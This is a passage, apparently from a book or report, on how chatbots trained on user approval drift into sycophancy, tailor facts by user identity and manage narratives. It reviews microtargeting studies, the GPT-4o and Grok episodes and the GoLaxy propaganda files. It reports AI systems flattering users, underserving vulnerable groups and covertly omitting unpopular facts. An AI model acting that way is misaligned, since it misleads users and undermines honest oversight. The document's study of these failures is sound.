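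OpenAI caught HH because its flattery was obvious and affected nearly everyone. The same investigation describes a less obvious failure that lasted longer. GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding. At the time, the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

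The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases show that serious harm to a small number of users can go unnoticed in a product with hundreds of millions of them, as the 2% figure would suggest. They don't show that training on ratings caused the harm, since a chatbot can be sycophantic for other reasons and people already in crisis may seek one out.

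In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The company was still measuring the same things as before the change, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

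The problem is not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The company could count these cases because it examined the answers for sycophancy instead of relying on users' opinions of them. Even that method would miss the false refund message, which looks like good service until someone checks it against the payment records.

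## When different people are told different things

A chatbot that gives different people different answers is harder to detect than one that flatters everyone, since each user sees only their own conversation. *Audience segmentation* means giving different groups different messages because the groups react differently. A deployer can set it up on purpose, but it can also arise because a language model adjusts to whoever it is talking to.

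### Sorting users on purpose

The simplest method is to split the results of an A/B test by group. Suppose the transit agency does this with its two explanations of the fare rise, message A (shortfall first) and message B (trains first). Commuters make up 60% of riders, and the table shows how many people press thumbs-up.

| | Commuters (60%) | Occasional riders (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
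| Message A for all | 8% | 4% | 6.4% |
| Message B for all | 5% | 9% | 6.6% |
| A for commuters, B for occasional riders | 8% | 9% | 8.4% |

The last column weights each group by its size, so approval under targeting is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4%. If the agency has to pick one message, it will pick B and get 6.6%. Giving each group its favorite of the existing messages raises approval by 1.8 percentage points, or 27%.

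Splitting the audience helps only because the groups rank the messages differently. If occasional riders also preferred A, even slightly, the agency would do best to send A to everyone.

The agency also has to know which group each rider belongs to. If it guesses correctly with probability *q*, approval will be 4.6 + 3.8*q* percent. Guessing right 80% of the time gives 7.6% approval, but below about 53% accuracy, the agency would get higher approval by sending everyone B. And comparing results across many traits, like testing many versions, will produce some differences that are due only to chance.

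A contextual bandit can automatically choose different messages for different people. Harukawa (2021) takes a related approach to campaign ads, training a model directly on people's candidate preferences instead of relying on a theory about which personality types respond to which ads.

### Sorting that nobody asked for

Training on user reactions can teach a chatbot to single people out, as it did with the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible to bad advice. Ordinary models also vary their answers depending on the user.

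Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added the same factual questions to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They then measured how likely two open models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, were to answer yes or no. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more common. Another set asked the model to recommend a salary, which, like the other answers, should not have depended on who was asking.

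In some of these areas, the models responded differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although gender does not affect eligibility. The models were also less likely to advise older users than younger ones to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and more likely to give older users politically conservative answers.

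"Differently" here means a statistically detectable shift in the probability of a yes, and thousands of conversations make even a tiny shift detectable. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a fifty-fifty answer by two or three percentage points. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions where each model's answers were least certain, so answers to everyday questions probably vary less. Still, a two-point shift across 100,000 questions about benefits would change about 2,000 answers.

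The problem may be worse for people who already have trouble getting information. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model tested did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for people with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may encourage less accurate answers to these users. That explanation is still a conjecture, but if it is right, the feedback loop is part of the cause.

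These models don't seem to lack the relevant knowledge. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 that the user was, for example, a senior citizen or a college graduate, then tested it on questions about common misconceptions. Its accuracy varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 identities. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy, whichever identity the model was given.

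The proposed remedy has three steps. Software removes any mention of identity that doesn't matter to the question, the model answers what is left, and an optional last step adapts the tone and checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The first two steps reduced the variation between identities by 77% on the misconceptions test, while an instruction not to use the user's identity reduced it by only 11%. A large reduction is almost guaranteed, because once the identity is gone, all 18 users have asked nearly the same question. The software looks only for explicit statements of identity, so it would miss clues in how someone writes.

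### Which differences matter

A lot of tailoring is good service. The transit chatbot should answer a Spanish speaker in Spanish, use short sentences with a child, and tell commuters about monthly passes and tourists about day tickets. A useful test, from the first step of Zhang and colleagues' method, is whether removing the person's identity would change the information needed to answer. A 70-year-old asking about fares needs to hear about the senior discount, but a rider's age doesn't change how much of the fare rise goes toward the shortfall.

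Tailoring does harm when the versions can't all be true. The chatbot makes incompatible promises if it tells commuters that the money will buy more rush-hour trains and tells occasional riders that the money will buy more weekend trains, but the agency can afford only one.

Tailoring can also do harm when every sentence is true. Suppose the agency is also closing its ticket offices. Commuters have passes and rarely use the offices, so they don't mind hearing about the closures, but occasional riders do. A system that maximizes approval would mention the closures only to commuters, and the riders who most need to know wouldn't be told. Approval would rise, but it might also rise if the chatbot started answering Spanish speakers in Spanish, so the agency can't tell from the score whether the tailoring is helpful or harmful.

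If messages A and B both mention the shortfall and the trains, but in different orders, riders who compare them will find no conflict. If A leaves out the trains and B leaves out the shortfall, the two groups will have different ideas about where their money goes. The agency could ask whether it would be comfortable with every rider reading every version.

### How much targeting gains

The 27% gain in the transit example depends on the groups disagreeing strongly. In real campaigns, people seem to respond to messages more similarly. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential race. Participants watched either randomly assigned campaign ads, from a set of 49, or a car insurance ad. The average campaign ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved vote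 intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, although Democrats responded more strongly to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones.

These small effects still leave some room for targeting. The estimated standard deviation of the effect on vote intention was 2 points, about three times the average effect, so a campaign that could match ads to groups might gain a lot in relative terms. The paper originally reported a P value of 0.96 for a test of whether the effects on voting varied across ads and groups, which gave no sign of variation. The *Errata* corrects it to 0.0961, which makes variation harder to rule out. The main conclusion still holds because it depends on the size of the variation, and even the larger effects were modest.

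Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested whether matching ads to people makes the ads more persuasive (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). In the first phase, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or got only basic facts. A machine learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on whom. In the second phase, with more than 5,000 people, ads matched on one attribute, such as party affiliation, were 70% more persuasive than the best single ad, and matching on several attributes added no further benefit.

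The benefit of targeting varied a lot between the two policies. For the immigration bill, targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024). In a second experiment, where different people saw ads on different issues, targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested ad.

Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a stock of finished ads. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about each participant, such as age, religion and party. It then wrote a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. Averaged over the issues, the three kinds of message moved opinions as follows:

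| Message | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the participant | 4.8 points |
| Tailored to someone else's attributes | 3.1 points |
| Best untargeted message | 6.2 points |

The difference between correctly tailored messages and untargeted ones could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes did clearly worse than untargeted ones, and giving GPT-4 more facts had no detectable benefit.

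*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and the other on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. A generic message worked about as well as one customized to the person's demographics and politics, or a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

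*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested personalization in political conversations between AI models and 76,977 British adults. Personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), while telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic prompt. One personalization method came close to a full feedback loop, using a reward model trained on personal data and earlier changes of opinion to choose the most persuasive reply. No personalization method, including this one, added more than 1 point.

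### Why the findings differ

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) appears to show a clear advantage for AI-written targeting. In the study, ChatGPT rewrote political ads to appeal to people who were either high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. People rated an ad as more persuasive when it matched their own level of openness.

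But this compares matched ads with mismatched ones, and a campaign that didn't target people would send everyone its best general ad. In the transit example, riders approve 8.4% of the time when they get the right message for their group and 4.6% when they get the wrong one. That 3.8-point gap is more than twice what the agency would gain over sending everyone message B. Hackenburg and Margetts' results show how misleading the comparison can be, since correct tailoring scored 1.7 points above false tailoring but 1.4 points below no tailoring.

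*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested AI-written donation appeals and found that wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

Simchon and colleagues also measured how persuasive people thought the ads were, not whether anyone changed their mind. They estimate that matching would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale, but that doesn't mean 2,490 votes would change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), for example, describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, points out that the ratings varied far more between ads than they did with personalization. A campaign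 would probably gain more by finding a better ad than by personalizing one.

The data used for tailoring also matters. Tappin and colleagues matched people to finished ads using evidence of how similar people had reacted. In the two GPT-4 studies, the model had to predict what would appeal to people from a list of their attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what the targeted groups believe or relied on stereotypes. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the customized messages made largely the same core arguments as the generic ones, so GPT-4 mostly changed the presentation.

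If reactions are a better guide than demographics, deployers with conversation logs are well placed to target their messages. David Rand, who worked on the Tappin study, told MIT News that a platform selling products can see who bought something and keep improving its targeting, while campaigns rarely find out how a voter was affected. A chatbot that optimizes for approval can get a thumbs-up within seconds. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' personalized reward model also learned from reactions and still gained less than a point. The gain may have been small because the baseline was a conversation in which the model could already respond to whatever the person said.

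The evidence therefore supports coarse targeting on some issues but gives little reason to think that detailed personal profiles add much. Better models or methods could change that, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they never concluded personalization was ineffective. These studies measured persuasion, not approval of a chatbot's answers. Tailoring might affect approval more, since people can enjoy an answer that suits them without changing their minds.

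### Responsiveness and shared claims

Defenders of segmentation see it as a way of listening to people. Baiocco (2021), in a paper for the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group, argues that targeting helps small, poorly funded movements find sympathetic people and encourages ads about policy instead of ads that only try to grab attention. Choosing one message by total approval can also be unfair. In the transit example, message B wins even though commuters, who are 60% of riders, prefer A.

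The main argument against segmentation is that it erodes the public record. Journalists, opponents and riders can all check an explanation that the agency gives to everyone, but if each group gets its own, a false claim may never reach anyone who has a reason to dispute it. In politics, targeting can also "distort political mandates", according to a German development agency report quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, because campaigns emphasize whatever each voter cares about rather than what the party plans to do. If half of a candidate's voters heard about tax cuts and the other half about hospitals, the election result doesn't show which policy they wanted.

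A message can harm a particular group even when its average effect is small. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that research on digital platforms usually focuses on average effects and often neglects differences between targeted groups. A message meant to keep certain people from voting may hardly change overall turnout if no one else sees it.

A deployer can keep most of the benefits by varying the presentation while holding the factual claims fixed. Messages should lose little persuasive power this way if the gains from targeting are as small as most of these studies suggest. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) argues similarly that broad appeals in climate campaigns can shift attitudes without hiding or emphasizing different things for different people. Warning people that a message is targeted seems a weaker safeguard. *Warning people that they are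 being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of pop-up warnings on ads tailored to personality, in which the ads kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

### Asking the same question as different people

Anyone can check whether a chatbot's facts depend on who is asking. The method that Kearney and colleagues used also works on a small scale:

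1. Choose a question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user, such as "Where will the money from the fare rise go?"
2. Write openings that suggest different people. A commuter might first ask about monthly passes, and a tourist about trains to the airport.
3. Start a new conversation for each opening, with any memory feature turned off, and then ask the question in exactly the same words.
4. Repeat this many times with each opening, because a language model can give the same person different answers.
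5. Have someone who doesn't know which opening was used list the factual claims in each answer, ignoring tone and order. Then compare how often each claim appears.

Suppose the transit chatbot mentions the shortfall in 45 of 50 conversations with commuters but only 30 of 50 with occasional riders. The formula for A/B tests gives a *z* of about 3.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only five conversations per group, a difference between five mentions and three could easily be chance. Incompatible promises are simpler to deal with, because one saved pair of answers is enough to ask the agency which is true.

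An outsider can't see the groups a deployer has built from account data or imitate years of purchases, and could easily miss something that affects one user in fifty. The deployer can run a better test by replaying real conversations from its logs and adding the same question to each. Even then, the chatbot could give everyone the same false answer, so someone still has to compare its answers with the agency's budget.

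## When reactions decide which account of events people hear

The transit agency's chatbot can mislead riders while saying only true things, for example by describing the new trains and never mentioning the budget shortfall. *Narrative management* means choosing facts, framing and omissions to move an audience's view in the direction the organization wants. Every press office does some of this. A feedback loop can have the same effect even if nobody at the agency has decided what riders should believe. It therefore isn't obvious when an adjusted explanation becomes manipulation, or who is responsible.

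### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. Unlike someone who gives in to a threat, someone who has been manipulated doesn't know why they acted.

The influence can be hidden even when every statement is true. In an example from Susser and colleagues, a person plans an evening of martinis despite knowing it is a bad idea. Their friends secretly agree to share articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the decision was good. In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's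 autonomy.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can already tell roughly why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking. On this view, influence is hidden when it violates an assumption that people can normally rely on.

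Riders who ask why the fare went up probably assume that the chatbot will give the main reason first. If it mentions the trains first because that calmed earlier riders, their assumption is wrong, and they can't tell from the reply.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break manipulation by an AI system into four elements:

- *Incentive*: influencing people in some way increases the system's reward during training.
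- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning that influence, and does so reliably, not by accident.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behavior.
- *Harm*: people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Harm is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison. Riders who hear only about the trains are worse informed than riders who hear everything, but they may be better informed than if they had never asked. People's opinions also change without a chatbot, and judging which changes are harmful involves political and moral choices.

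### When nobody meant to manipulate

The two accounts disagree about whether a system can manipulate people when nobody intended it to. Susser and colleagues say manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues look for intent in the system's own pattern of behavior, so on their account a chatbot can manipulate people even if its designers didn't want it to. They stress that this doesn't excuse the designers.

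If an employee tells the transit chatbot to lead with the trains so that riders won't think about the shortfall, there can be a manipulator under both accounts. If an A/B test picked that version instead and the staff looked only at the score, no person intended to hide anything, so the strict definition of Susser and colleagues doesn't apply. Carroll and colleagues would still find an incentive and some covertness. Whether they would also find intent depends on whether the chatbot keeps leaving out the shortfall, because doing so once while trying out different replies would be an accident.

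Susser and colleagues narrow this gap themselves. Proving that someone was manipulated requires evidence about what went on in their mind, so they focus on *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a similar approach to chatbots. It suggests using the designer's intention, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. Carroll and colleagues also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that human manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

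Baron's description fits an agency that demands fewer complaints without asking how the chatbot reduces them. Foreseeability is the better standard for deployers, because a strict intent requirement would give the agency a reason not to read its own logs. After the GPT-4o update, it is also hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a model learning to put pleasing people ahead of accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point to guilt trips, which can work even when the target sees what is happening. Susser and colleagues say that a person who recognizes a guilt trip has been coerced or moved by a bad reason, rather than manipulated. Telling people about a tactic ends the manipulation if only hidden influence is manipulative, but if guilt trips count, a chatbot could announce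 its tactic and still be manipulating people.

### Four questions for the transit agency

The agency doesn't have to settle these disputes before checking its chatbot. The four elements suggest four practical questions:

1. Is the target understanding or approval?
2. Would the omitted fact change the hearer's judgment?
3. Does an unpopular correction survive the next update?
4. Would the organization publish the change and its reason?

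An agency that scores its chatbot on how calm users are has an incentive to leave out the shortfall. To identify what they are optimizing for, staff should check the metrics they used to choose the last version, since a mission statement about informing the public doesn't affect which version wins an A/B test.

The second question separates harmful omissions from harmless ones. Riders don't need to know the interest rate on the agency's bonds, for example. To test whether the shortfall matters, the agency could show 400 randomly chosen riders an explanation that omits it and another 400 the full explanation, then ask both groups whether the fare rise is justified. Suppose 60% of the first group say yes and 50% of the second. The formula for A/B tests gives a *z* of 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the omission has changed the answer of about one rider in ten. Unfortunately,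 a manager could also use this result to see how much approval the agency gains by leaving out the shortfall.

The third question tests for something close to what Carroll and colleagues call intent. Suppose the chatbot has been telling riders that all the money will go to trains, and staff add a correction that riders dislike. If each weekly update has a 20% chance of dropping the correction, the chance that it survives ten updates is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If the system keeps returning to the popular version after staff restore the correction, it is behaving as though it were trying to hide the facts. Staff can prevent this by rejecting any version without the correction, however well it scores.

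The last question is whether the change is covert, and here the agency's reason for the change matters more than the change itself. The agency could comfortably announce that its chatbot now begins with the trains because most riders ask about them, but it would be less comfortable announcing that the chatbot no longer mentions the shortfall because riders complained when it did. This test is rough, because an agency could publish a false reason or have a good reason for secrecy, such as not helping people evade fares.

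By these standards, leading with the trains and then explaining the shortfall is a mild problem. The agency is pursuing the wrong goal, but riders still get the fact they need. Leaving out the shortfall is much worse, especially if the agency knows hearing about it would change people's minds.

### A vaccine chatbot built around people's concerns

VIRA is a relatively benign example. The International Vaccine Access Center at Johns Hopkins University launched this chatbot in 2021 to answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines. *Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults* describes how the team gathered people's concerns from Twitter, public Zoom forums and FAQ pages. VIRA's software, from IBM, can condense many comments into their main points and estimate how common each point is. At first VIRA could respond to 100 such points, with up to four styles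 of answer for each. The team also asked young city dwellers and public health workers which styles they preferred.

People's reactions therefore influenced which questions VIRA could answer and how its answers sounded. This feedback came before the launch, so it is an example of audience research shaping a chatbot rather than a feedback loop based on conversation logs. *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot for Young Adults* describes the aim as providing reliable, up-to-date information that people could ask for in their own words.

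The team also hoped to persuade people. It regarded vaccine hesitancy as a public health problem, and when drafting the answers it considered evidence that emotional messages about social and physical consequences influence people. But people who open a vaccine chatbot from a school of public health can guess that its makers favor vaccination.

Answering the same concern in several styles doesn't have to change the facts, though this is an inference from the design, not a finding about VIRA's answers. A vaccine chatbot would fail the second question if it stopped mentioning a side effect because people who read about it became less willing to get vaccinated.

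### Changes to Grok after Musk complained

In 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk disliked the answer and said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns. That July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had been given new instructions to assume some information from the media was biased. Musk had previously criticized it for "parroting legacy media".

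The *New York Times* tested how far such changes moved Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder adds that an instruction to be "politically incorrect" was among those that pushed answers right, and that xAI later rolled back some changes after Grok made extreme or offensive statements.

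The public record consists of Musk's complaints, the instructions and the changes in Grok's answers. The claim that the complaints caused the changes is partly an inference from their timing, but a strong one, because Musk announced the fix in advance in the fertility case. None of this evidence suggests that xAI aggregated users' reactions and acted on them. Musk's judgment is a much better explanation, so Grok isn't an example of the full feedback loop. The case does show that a deployer can manage a narrative without sentiment analytics, and that the attempt may not work as planned, given how many answers moved left.

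An earlier change to Grok is easier to judge. In February 2025, users discovered that a system prompt update had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Anyone asking Grok who spreads misinformation would want to know that its instructions protected its owner. The company disowned the change once it became public, which suggests the company would not have been willing to publish the change with a reason for it.

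### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, is an extreme case. In 2025 Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security released nearly 400 pages of its internal files as *The GoLaxy Documents*. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to the *New York Times* report *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (Barnes, 2025). Most of the files are undated, and the rest come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

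One of the GoLaxy files is a script for presenting a propaganda system called GoPro to leaders of the Academy. It describes monitoring 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong and picking out more than 3,000 who were involved in the debate over the 2020 national security law. AI then helps write messages suited to the political situation and the audience's habits, and can reword one text in several ways without changing its meaning. The team claims to have several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram to spread the messages. A related text lists "assessment feedback" among the technical problems the system addresses. In the script, the team also admits that GoPro still falls short of what the state needs, and asks for more resources.

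Another file, closer to a working product, is a report on public opinion in Taiwan for the week ending December 1, 2023, shortly before a presidential election. GoLaxy counted 634,448 posts and reactions and estimated how favorable discussion of particular topics was. When the opposition candidate Hou Yu-ih proposed letting students from mainland China work in Taiwan, only 6% of the discussion was positive. The report ends with advice for the Chinese side, including mobilizing online commenters to counter claims that Hou's camp was selling out Taiwan to China.

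The Taiwan report is direct evidence that GoLaxy measured opinion and recommended messages in response. It doesn't show that anyone posted those messages, or that the public's reaction to them shaped the next round of recommendations.

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, who led the analysis at Vanderbilt, go further in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay reprinted by the *Salt Lake Tribune*. They write that GoLaxy has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also describe AI personas that hold conversations and adapt in real time, but acknowledge that the documents contain no specific examples of those conversations. The university's announcement, *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), says more cautiously that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" such campaigns.

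Barnes reports that the files don't make clear whether GoPro generated and distributed targeted propaganda automatically, or how well GoLaxy's campaigns worked. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein recalls that sections of the company's website began to disappear after the *Times* contacted it, including one on its government relationships. The deletions make the denial harder to believe, but they aren't evidence that the personas worked.

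Accounts from 2026 still differ on how far the technology has come. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) states without qualification that GoLaxy uses its profiles to manipulate people through adaptable personas. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), which draws on procurement records and company websites as well as the leak, concludes that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing and that most products still depend on people, with software assigning them tasks and talking points. GoLaxy itself struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money.

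Ohlberg's account of the domestic market is at least as relevant to ordinary deployers. A 2016 directive made Chinese government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", and courts, hospitals and tax bureaus now routinely buy software to track what people say about them. Officials' careers can suffer if criticism spreads, so they have a reason to make complaints stop whether or not the complaints are justified, just as the transit agency does when it scores its chatbot on calm. The documentary evidence for this incentive is much stronger than the evidence for conversational AI personas.

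GoLaxy's plan would be deceptive even if every message were accurate, because the accounts falsely appear to belong to ordinary people. People using a transit chatbot can at least see whose it is.

### If every explanation selects its facts

Press officers might reply that the transit agency is only doing what they have always done. Any explanation has to leave things out and put something first, and it is sensible to find out which wording people understand. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that software that chooses math exercises would be useless if it didn't influence what students believe. People can also agree to be influenced. Susser and colleagues accept that some selective information, such as nutrition labels, helps people decide.

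This is a good reply to the claim that all framing is manipulation, but it doesn't justify every choice of facts. A nutrition label that left out sugar because shoppers disliked seeing it would also be selective, yet it would no longer help them choose.

AI also increases the number of versions of a message that an organization can produce. A press office might write three explanations of the fare rise, which a manager could read in full, but a chatbot can write a new one for every rider. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that organizations using personalized messages may produce so many versions that they can't monitor them all or recover them later. Benson told Vanderbilt that GoLaxy had removed the old limits of cost and labor on propaganda. Ohlberg's findings suggest that this claim is premature for networks of fake people, but an agency with an ordinary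 chatbot no longer faces those limits.

Frequent updates make mistakes harder to trace. The agency could use 52 explanations in a year if it updates weekly. A journalist who hears in March that the chatbot misled people in January can't check by asking it again, and the agency may not be able to check either unless it has kept the old prompts, model versions and logs.

Private conversations also don't get the scrutiny that a press release does, and a rider may take the chatbot's answer as a direct reply, not as publicity. Unlike a reader of a press release, the rider can ask whether the money is for anything besides trains, and a well-designed chatbot would then explain the shortfall. But riders who have never heard of the shortfall are unlikely to ask.

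## Evidence from political campaigns

Political campaigns tested messages on voters long before they had chatbots. A campaign with ten finished ads can show each one to a random sample of voters, ask how they plan to vote, and spend its budget on the ad that most increased its support. This is a slow version of the feedback loop, but it uses a better measure than most, because how voters say they will vote is much closer to what a campaign wants than a thumbs-up is.

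### What testing an ad is worth

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 such experiments, which 51 campaigns ran around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The campaigns used Swayable, a company that tests ads in online surveys. The experiments covered 617 video ads and about 500,000 respondents. Every ad supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Some respondents saw an ad, and others saw a public service video on a subject such as texting while driving. Most then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Swayable shared every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns could not withhold disappointing results.

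The table shows how far the average ad moved vote choice, in percentage points, and how much the ads' true effects varied after the researchers removed variation due to chance. The 2018 spread comes from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects a figure of 1.5 in the article's text.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 |
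| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On average across the results, the spread between ads was about half the size of a typical ad's effect. If a typical ad moves vote choice by one point, a good one might move it by 1.5 and a poor one by 0.5. The difference is tiny for any one viewer but adds up for a campaign about to buy millions of views.

Effective ads are very hard to identify without testing them. Research assistants rated each ad on features that academics or consultants consider important, such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal and whether it gave new facts. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature was associated with larger effects in each set of elections. Only one of 39 checks gave a consistent, statistically clear result, which was that pushier ads in 2020 did more to improve people's opinion of a candidate. But pushiness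 did not reliably predict effects on vote choice, and the raters barely agreed on which ads were pushy. According to the corrected figures, the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that what persuades people depends on the circumstances at the time. An ad about a candidate's experience may work well after an opponent has attacked that experience but have little effect a month earlier. If so, a campaign has to keep testing its ads because earlier results may no longer apply.

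The researchers simulated a typical US Senate campaign to estimate the value of making and testing extra ads. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained. Under those assumptions, a campaign should spend roughly 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing extra ads.

| Media budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing |
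|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 |

The richer campaign has five times the money but gains almost ten times as many votes from testing. It can afford to test more ads on larger samples, and it shows the winning ad to more people. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections.

These gains are simulated. The researchers estimate that the effects of ads are about 100 times smaller in real elections than in surveys, and the simulation assumes that the differences between ads shrink by the same proportion as the average effect. Nobody has tested that assumption. If the ad that wins in a survey loses its lead when people half-watch it between other commercials, testing is worth much less. Four of the article's eight authors declared a financial interest in Swayable, although the academics analyzed the data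 independently and could publish whatever they found.

Campaigns evidently think the testing is worthwhile. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest US House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022.

### Texting bots in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterm elections, some US campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. These campaigns can study each voter's replies, whereas a campaign that shows thousands of people the same video after an ad test gets no replies from them. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, published in July 2026, describes three companies that sell this service: Convos, Vector Political and Akillion. A person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the recipient answers.

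Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how Convos uses a campaign's biographies, policies and event details to prepare an AI agent that answers voters' questions. Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, says the agent replies within 30 seconds in any language.

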